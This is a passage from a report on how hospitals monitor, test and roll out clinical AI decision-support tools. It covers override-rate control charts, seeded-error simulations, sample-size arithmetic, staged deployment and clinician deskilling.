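Two people should judge each case separately, with a third to settle disagreements. Simple percentage agreement flatters reviewers when most overrides are appropriate, so researchers use Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers each call 80% of overrides appropriate, they would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 86%, kappa is (0.86 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

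Agreement between reviewers has been higher in studies of drug alerts. Slight and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.84 for the 80 charts that a second reviewer read. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports 0.93 for 300 overrides, with reviewers who did not know any individual's override rate. In the Saudi hospitals, kappa was 0.71 in a pilot. Reviewers will probably agree less about sepsis, where the diagnosis is often disputed. If kappa is below about 0.6, the committee should tighten its written criteria before drawing conclusions.

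If two reviewers each spend ten minutes per case, forty cases a month take more than 13 hours of staff time. The hospital has to budget that time before it promises a review.

### A monthly control chart

Case review is slow, and a hospital also needs an early sign that something has changed. A control chart plots the override rate each month between two limits that chance alone would seldom cross. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal to borrow this method from manufacturing to detect "special-cause" variation, meaning an unexpected change that someone should explain. For a usual rate p and n alerts a month, the limits are:

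p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With a baseline override rate of 30% and 200 alerts a month, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, which gives limits of about 20% and 40%. A month with 75 overrides (37.5%) needs no special explanation, but one with 85 (42.5%) does.

| Alerts a month | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% | 49% |
| 200 | 20% | 40% |
| 800 | 25% | 35% |

If the true override rate rose to 40% and stayed there, any one month would have only about an even chance of crossing the chart's upper limit. Quality departments therefore often add a second rule, which is to investigate whenever eight points in a row fall on the same side of the baseline. In the 1,000-recommendation example, the unsafe share would have to reach about 20% before the expected override rate reached 40%, so a chart with no signals does not show that the software is safe.

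The formula also assumes that each decision is independent. If one nurse dismisses five alerts for one patient, those dismissals are closer to one decision than to five, and the hospital should count them once.

#### Interpreting a rise or a fall

The chart should also show the number of alerts. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) looked at about 1,500 kinds of pop-up alert at the Mayo Clinic over six months. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides, and three of the eleven had increased sharply in number. The override rate averaged about 95% both for those three and for the eight stable ones, so the rate alone would not have identified the three.

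One of the three alerts warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match the infection. Technical staff found no fault in its logic. Interviews linked the surge to several factors, including Mayo's decision to end universal masking for COVID-19 around that time. Retraining the nurses who dismissed the alert would not have addressed that policy change.

A rise in overrides can also follow a software update or a change in the data. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives the examples of a new laboratory instrument that shifts test values and a new guideline that changes how treatment relates to outcome. The quickest checks are the software version, the input data and recent policy changes, in that order. A fall in overrides is just as hard to interpret, as it was among the radiologists reading lung scans. Staff may also have become afraid to object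 after a colleague was reprimanded. The sample of accepted recommendations will help show the cause.

Even clinicians with perfect judgement will override more alerts in a patient group where fewer alerts are right, so differences in override rates between groups are easy to misread. In their 2026 study of the Epic model, Wong and colleagues found that performance closely followed how common sepsis was in each group, with no major departures from this pattern by age, sex, race or ethnicity. A hospital meeting SB 503's monitoring duty should therefore compare wrong acceptances and wrong rejections across groups in reviewed cases, and use override rates only to decide where to look.

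The same applies to differences between staff. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* recommends separating override rates by ward, seniority and role. It notes that a specialist who overrides most alerts and a junior who accepts most may have different problems. The specialist may be seeing poorly targeted alerts, while the junior may be relying on them too much.

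### When to retune, suspend or report

No published standard sets the point at which a hospital must switch off a clinical AI system. These triggers are suggestions:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The override rate crosses a limit, or stays on one side for eight months | Investigate within a week, and leave the alert unchanged for now |
| Reviewed cases contain clearly more wrong advice than in local testing, or alerts double with no increase in useful action | Retune: change the threshold, repair the data feed or silence repeats, then test before release |
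| The system uses another patient's data, a closed-loop device restarts itself, or alerts keep staff from seeing sick patients | Suspend the affected function at once and use the fallback |
| The system may have contributed to a death or serious injury | Save the logs, suspend if the fault could recur, and report |

*Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* gives numerical examples, such as an alarm when accuracy differs by more than 10% between patient groups. Such figures are useful for prompting an investigation, but a 10% gap matters far more in a system that controls infusions automatically than in one that sends reminders.

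In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan suspended alerts from the Epic sepsis model because nurses reported getting too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared alerts in the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with those in the third week after it. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients who triggered one rose from 9% to 21%.

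Alerts increased partly because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker. The study did not measure the alerts' accuracy, and some of the extra ones may have been correct. Pausing the alerts can still be right when staff have no capacity to respond, but the hospital then loses the correct warnings too. It should first consider a smaller step, such as removing the automatic orders, pausing alerts on one ward or returning to the previous version.

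Whoever oversees the system overnight needs the authority and the technical means to take that step. Li and Wang recommend that the hospital and the manufacturer define alert thresholds, corrective actions and rollback procedures before deployment.

Retuning is risky if engineers treat every override as a correction. Singh and colleagues imagine 35 of 50 primary care doctors rejecting a recommended heart failure drug because they are unsure how to start it. A system that learned from those rejections would stop recommending a drug that patients need. The company has not yet published a test of its framework, but the same problem could arise in an emergency department. If night staff reject correct sepsis alerts because no physician is free, raising the alert threshold would hide the staffing problem and cause the system to miss patients with sepsis. Engineers should retune the system only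 on cases that have been reviewed.

If software that counts as a medical device may have contributed to a death, US rules require the hospital to report it to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. If the software may have contributed to a serious injury, the hospital must report it to the manufacturer. These duties apply even in cases of user error, including when the clinician should have overridden the advice. Reporting malfunctions that harmed nobody is voluntary, but hospitals should do it because other sites may be reporting the same problem to the manufacturer. For software that device law doesn't cover, the purchase contract has to create the reporting duty.

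### Who sees the names

Staff who expect a supervisor to use their entries against them will choose the blandest reason on the menu. But reviewers sometimes need to know who made an entry, whether to ask a nurse what she saw or to help a clinician who closes every alert unread.

Ranking individuals by override rate has little value. A nurse in the San Diego departments would get about 20 sepsis alerts a year. If the baseline override rate is 30%, the control limits for 20 alerts run from 0% to 61%, so nearly any individual rate could be due to chance. Managers would therefore lose little by seeing only totals for large groups.

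S. 2997, the Senate bill, would prohibit sharing override data on identifiable clinicians in most circumstances, but a hospital can also separate the uses of the data without a law:

- The treating team sees the full entry, since the next shift has to know who withheld the fluid and why.
- Reviewers see a code, and a coordinator outside the line of management can match it to a name if they have a question.
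- Managers see group totals, and learn a name only if the review finds deliberate falsification or a refusal to examine patients.

Replacing staff names with codes gives little protection on a night shift with two nurses, because the time of the entry is enough to identify the person. A small unit could pool its cases with another ward's or have outsiders review them.

American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. For US hospitals, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 largely prevents people who sue from obtaining analyses prepared for a patient safety organisation, an outside body that collects such reports. The Act does not protect the patient's chart, so a court could read the override entry. An entry written at the time, such as "dialysis, 250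 ml instead, look again at 14:35", would be much easier to defend than a blank field.

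## Training staff and testing the protocol

A hospital that relies on case review will find weaknesses in its protocol only after staff have used it on patients. It can find some weaknesses earlier by letting staff practise with software that makes mistakes, then testing whether they catch new mistakes. Experiments suggest this practice helps, but mainly against the type of mistake people have practised on.

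### Practising with a system that fails

Psychologists in Berlin tested whether it is enough to warn people that an automated aid can be wrong. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, the aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs before accepting it.

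Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) ran one such experiment with 24 people. Some were only told that the aid might fail, while others also experienced failures during training. The second group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though some people still checked too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least. However, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports that in the group's earlier work, people who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked no more than others while the aid was silent.

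That second 2008 experiment tried the reverse, with another 24 students. During practice, the aid failed to announce two of ten faults for half of them, while the other half only received a warning. In the later test, 80% of the warned group overlooked the first fault that the aid missed, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed alarms. But this practice did not help participants reject a wrong diagnosis at the end, which 74% of all participants followed.

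A nurse who has practised rejecting false sepsis alerts may be no better at noticing a septic patient when there is no alert. Training needs a separate exercise for each kind of failure: a false alert, a missing alert, a wrong dose and a false all-clear.

Seeing one wrong automated diagnosis can be enough to make people less likely to follow another. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) gave 88 students a wrong automated diagnosis at the end of a session. Of those who had seen no earlier failure, 9 of 44 (20%) followed it, compared with 2 of 44 (4.5%) of those who had seen one wrong diagnosis at the start. The second group also checked more of the relevant readings without taking significantly longer.

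Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that contradicted it, and four of those seemed not to have taken in what they saw. A log that records a nurse opening the blood results therefore doesn't prove that the nurse took them in. After a training exercise, the instructor should ask the nurse what specific results were, such as the potassium level.

The participants were students in a laboratory, and at most about two hours passed between the first failure and the last, so the experiments do not show whether the benefit would last six months in a hospital. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the field, is more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects experts as well as novices. Both positions can be correct if training reduces the bias without removing it.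 The review adds that complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, so training in a quiet classroom leaves out the conditions that cause it.

### Trials with clinicians

Recent trials with physicians show little about what training achieves. Like the Pakistani trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* had no untrained group, since all 72 physicians had AI training. It tested traffic-light warning labels based on accuracy ratings by three other language models. A hospital that copied these labels would depend on those models to detect the first model's mistakes.

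In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, novices who had AI help while learning were later better at telling right AI recommendations from wrong ones. They rejected wrong recommendations significantly more often at one of the cut-offs the researchers used to turn the AI's probability into a diagnosis, but there was no difference at another.

In less encouraging work by Waldock and colleagues, cited in *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model*, medical students who had received specific training identified AI errors with only 56% accuracy. If half the answers contained errors, guessing would have scored 50%. Warnings may still be worth the few seconds they take. In experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias, but the participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical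 task.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend training clinicians with deliberately wrong AI recommendations, along with contradiction checks and a diagnostic time-out when the advice conflicts with the patient's condition. The Berlin results support training with wrong recommendations, but the course should also include surprising recommendations that are right. Otherwise, staff will learn to reject surprising recommendations.

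### Building a realistic test

The protocol should be tested on cases that staff have not seen before, because the test is meant to show whether the protocol works, not to train them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that many trials of diagnostic AI have used written cases that do not change. The Imperial College simulation is a better model for testing a bedside protocol, but the test should add a running clock, other patients and less obvious errors in the AI's recommendations.

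The simulation should include several seeded errors, which are deliberately wrong recommendations that test whether staff catch them. It should also include two kinds of correct advice and a patient for whom the software gives no alert.

| Case | What staff encounter | Correct response | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme error | Software suggests five times the current noradrenaline rate for a patient with normal blood pressure | Keep the current rate and call a physician | Wrong acceptance |
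| Subtle error | Software suggests a 30% increase, using a blood pressure from before the last change | Measure again before changing the rate | Wrong acceptance |
| Correct advice that looks odd | Software finds a blocked artery on an ECG that does not meet the standard criteria | Repeat the ECG and call the cardiologist | Wrong rejection |
| Missing alert | The patient is mottled and newly confused, but the screen shows nothing | Call a physician at once | Omission error |
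| Ordinary correct advice | A sepsis alert for a patient who looks septic | Treat within the time limit | Wrong rejection or delay |

*These cases are examples, and local specialists would have to check them.*

In the simulation, timing starts when the recommendation appears, and the patient gets worse if nobody acts. Interruptions should follow a script so that every team faces the same ones, such as a phone call during the contradiction check, an alarm from the next bed, and a senior colleague who says "just do what it says". If a broken sensor causes the software's error, the simulation should include the other alarms that the sensor would set off. Boeing left the equivalent alarms out of its simulations. A department with one physician at night should also run the test with one physician.

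Mastrianni and colleagues set their simulated system to be right 75% of the time, to include enough errors without making clinicians distrust it. A 25% error rate would be too high for testing a dosing tool that is right 95% of the time in practice, because staff who have just caught one mistake will look harder for the next. The best measure of everyday behaviour is how each person responds to the first planted error of the session, after a run of correct advice.

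#### Agreeing on the right answers

A panel has to agree on the correct response to each case before the test, which can be difficult. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians without AI chose the optimal treatment in only 47% of 225 decisions about deliberately complex cases. If experienced panel members cannot agree on a dose, the case is useful for discussion but should not count towards an error rate.

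Each clinician in that experiment also decided one case without AI, which provides a baseline. A hospital would ideally compare three groups: staff without the software, staff with the software but no protocol, and staff with both. Each person should be randomly assigned to only one group, because anyone who takes the test twice will be more suspicious the second time.

#### Counting both kinds of error

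The main measures are the share of wrong recommendations that staff accept, the share of right ones they reject, the time from recommendation to first treatment, and the number of escalations. The hospital should report omission errors separately. It should also record how many escalations were answered in time.

A change that reduces one error can increase the other. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), software that withheld its inaccurate predictions and deferred to the clinician reduced the overall harm from automation bias, but led to more false negatives. A protocol could have a similar effect, as these invented results show:

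| | Software only | Software and protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 18 of 60 (30%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Right advice rejected | 12 of 120 (10%) | 24 of 120 (20%) |
| Median time to treatment | 9 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Escalations | 15 | 45 |
| Harm per 100 recommendations if F is 6 and R is 9 | 108 | 156 |
| Harm per 100 recommendations if F is 9 and R is 1 | 62 | 34 |

As before, F is the harm of following wrong advice and R is the harm of rejecting right advice. The last two rows assume that 80% of recommendations are right in everyday use, and they leave out the harm caused by the delay. The protocol cuts wrong acceptances by two-thirds, but it does more harm than good when missing a treatment is worse than giving it needlessly. It would be worth adopting for the dangerous treatment in the last row, as long as someone is free to answer three times as many calls.

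### How many seeded errors are enough

A hospital that runs 60 seeded errors and sees staff catch all of them might conclude that the protocol never fails. But if staff really missed 5% of such errors, they would still have nearly a 5% chance of catching all 60 (0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046). For a test of n independent trials with no misses, the upper 95% limit on the true miss rate is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 60 trials, the limit is 4.9%. A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of trials.

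| Seeded errors, all caught | Upper 95% limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The 5% limit is one-sided, and the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval for 60 trials without a miss would be about 6%. A single miss in 60 raises the one-sided limit to nearly 8%. If the software makes 100 wrong recommendations a month, a 5% miss rate means five of them reach patients, so a perfect score on 60 trials may still be too little evidence for a dangerous drug.

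Repeated trials by the same person weaken the figure further. Ten clinicians who each face six seeded errors produce 60 results, but a careful clinician will tend to catch all six and a careless one will tend to miss several. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ is how similar one person's results are to each other, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical):

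design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 2, so the 60 trials give about as much information as 30 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 4.9% to 9.5%. If ρ is 1, the hospital has in effect tested ten people once each, and the limit is 26%. The hospital cannot estimate ρ from a test without any misses, so it has to assume a value. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast imaging decisions, handles the same problem by grouping the decisions of its 20 trainee doctors into 20 clusters, one per doctor.

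People also learn during the test. In the Berlin experiment with missed alarms, 80% of the group that had received only a warning overlooked the first missed alarm, and 22% overlooked the second. Averaging the two would hide how poorly people did when unprepared, so sixty clinicians who each meet one seeded error provide much better evidence than ten who each meet six. A department could collect these results over several months of routine training, if staff can be persuaded not to tell colleagues about the cases.

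A comparison of staff with and without the protocol needs 60 independent seeded errors in each group to have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong acceptances from 30% to 10%. For the same chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 15%, it needs about 120 in each group.

### Introducing the system in stages

Simulation tests staff using invented patients. To find out how the software performs on the hospital's own patients, a hospital can first run it silently, which means the software processes live data but the people giving care don't see its recommendations. The table lists suggested conditions for moving from a silent trial to wider use.

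| Stage | Who sees the output | Conditions for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Reviewers only | Positive predictive value and missed cases are within the range the protocol assumed; staff could handle the number of alerts; no results went to the wrong patient's record |
| Lower-acuity use | Staff caring for stable patients | Staff answer nearly all alerts within the time limit; reviewed errors are no more frequent than in the simulation; staff have passed a downtime drill |
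| Higher-acuity use | Emergency and intensive care staff, first on shifts with senior cover, then at night | No move to the next shift or unit until the same checks are satisfactory there |

The length of the silent stage should depend on the number of alerts. If 40 of 200 alerts are correct, the positive predictive value is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 26%. That is precise enough to distinguish a predictive value of 20% from one of 40%, but 20 alerts would be too few. The hospital should also run the software silently on its sickest patients, since good results in stable patients may not carry over to intensive care.

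During silent running, a reviewer may see a correct warning about a patient who is still untreated. The reviewer must then call the team, even though this spoils the measurement for that patient. Reviewing the results in batches a few days later makes such cases rarer, but it also means nobody acts on warnings that might have helped. The hospital should decide how to handle this before silent running starts, and keep that stage no longer than necessary.

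Darla and colleagues also propose starting with lower-acuity uses. Staff have more time to notice an error when patients are stable, and the error usually does less harm. Darla and colleagues instead argue that clinicians trust AI most in these uses, which is a weaker reason because clinicians who trust the software may check it less.

Each stage must also be reversible. If clinicians accept wrong recommendations more often after the system reaches intensive care, the hospital should return that unit to silent running while it investigates. The hospital continues monitoring after the last stage.

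### Whether staff lose the skills to work without AI

The protocol depends on clinicians who can still read an ECG or assess a sick patient without the software. Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial plants, argued that someone who has to take over from automation needs to be more skilled than average, because takeovers usually happen when something unusual has gone wrong. If staff practise less once the software does the routine work, they may lack the skill they need to take over.

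The study most often cited for this danger comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI to find polyps. The centres then switched the AI on or off according to the date of the examination, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

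Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients when working without it. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

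The study has several weaknesses, many of which Budzyń and colleagues list themselves:

- The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the extra workload might explain the fall.
- The patients before and after were different people, with different reasons for the examination.
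- The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start fell the most, which could partly be a return to their usual level.
- The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

In the study's second period, the detection rate with AI switched on was 25.3%, which is also below the earlier 28.4%, though that difference could be chance. If doctors had lost only their ability to work unaided, the AI would probably have made up for it. A lower rate both with and without AI fits a change in patients or workload at least as well as it fits a loss of skill. Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill. If AI did cause the fall, they may have paid less attention when it was off, which could be easier to reverse.

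Sánchez calls the finding a signal from a single before-and-after study. Budzyń and two co-authors describe it as hypothesis-generating and ask for proper trials in their reply to letters about it, published alongside van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025).

Other evidence suggests that using AI can improve people's own judgment. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that clinicians using an AI system learned to avoid common mistakes before it alerted them. People who trained with AI in the cancer diagnosis experiment also judged cases better on their own afterwards. Timing may explain the difference. The primary care system alerted clinicians to mistakes after they made them, which works as feedback, while a polyp detector marks the screen during the search.

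### Practice without the AI, and downtime drills

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. The audits are good advice, but switching the AI off may not be enough. After the AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still worked without it in nearly half of their examinations, and their detection rate in those examinations fell. Practice probably needs feedback to do much good.

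An emergency department could ask each clinician to read ten stored ECGs a month without AI, and show them the confirmed diagnoses straight afterwards. Triage nurses could do the same with old cases. Using past cases avoids withholding a useful tool from current patients. The department should collect the first results during silent running, before anyone depends on the software, so that it can recognise a later decline in unaided performance. Ten readings a month are too few to judge one person, but 40 clinicians would produce 400, which could reveal a decline across the department.

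A downtime drill tests whether the department can keep working when the software stops. In an announced drill, the nurse in charge declares that the sepsis alerts are off, and staff score patients by hand. If a department has 24 patients and each score takes four minutes, scoring them all takes 96 minutes of nursing time, or 32 minutes each for three nurses. The drill will show whether three nurses can spare that time and whether staff can find the paper forms.

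An unannounced failure is more dangerous, so the hospital should rehearse it only in simulation. It should measure how long staff take to notice the failure and, after a restart, to sort through the backlog of alerts.

No study establishes how often to hold these drills. Twice a year is a reasonable start, with at least one at night. New staff should take part in their first months, because some of them will have trained entirely with AI and a drill may be their first attempt at the job without it.
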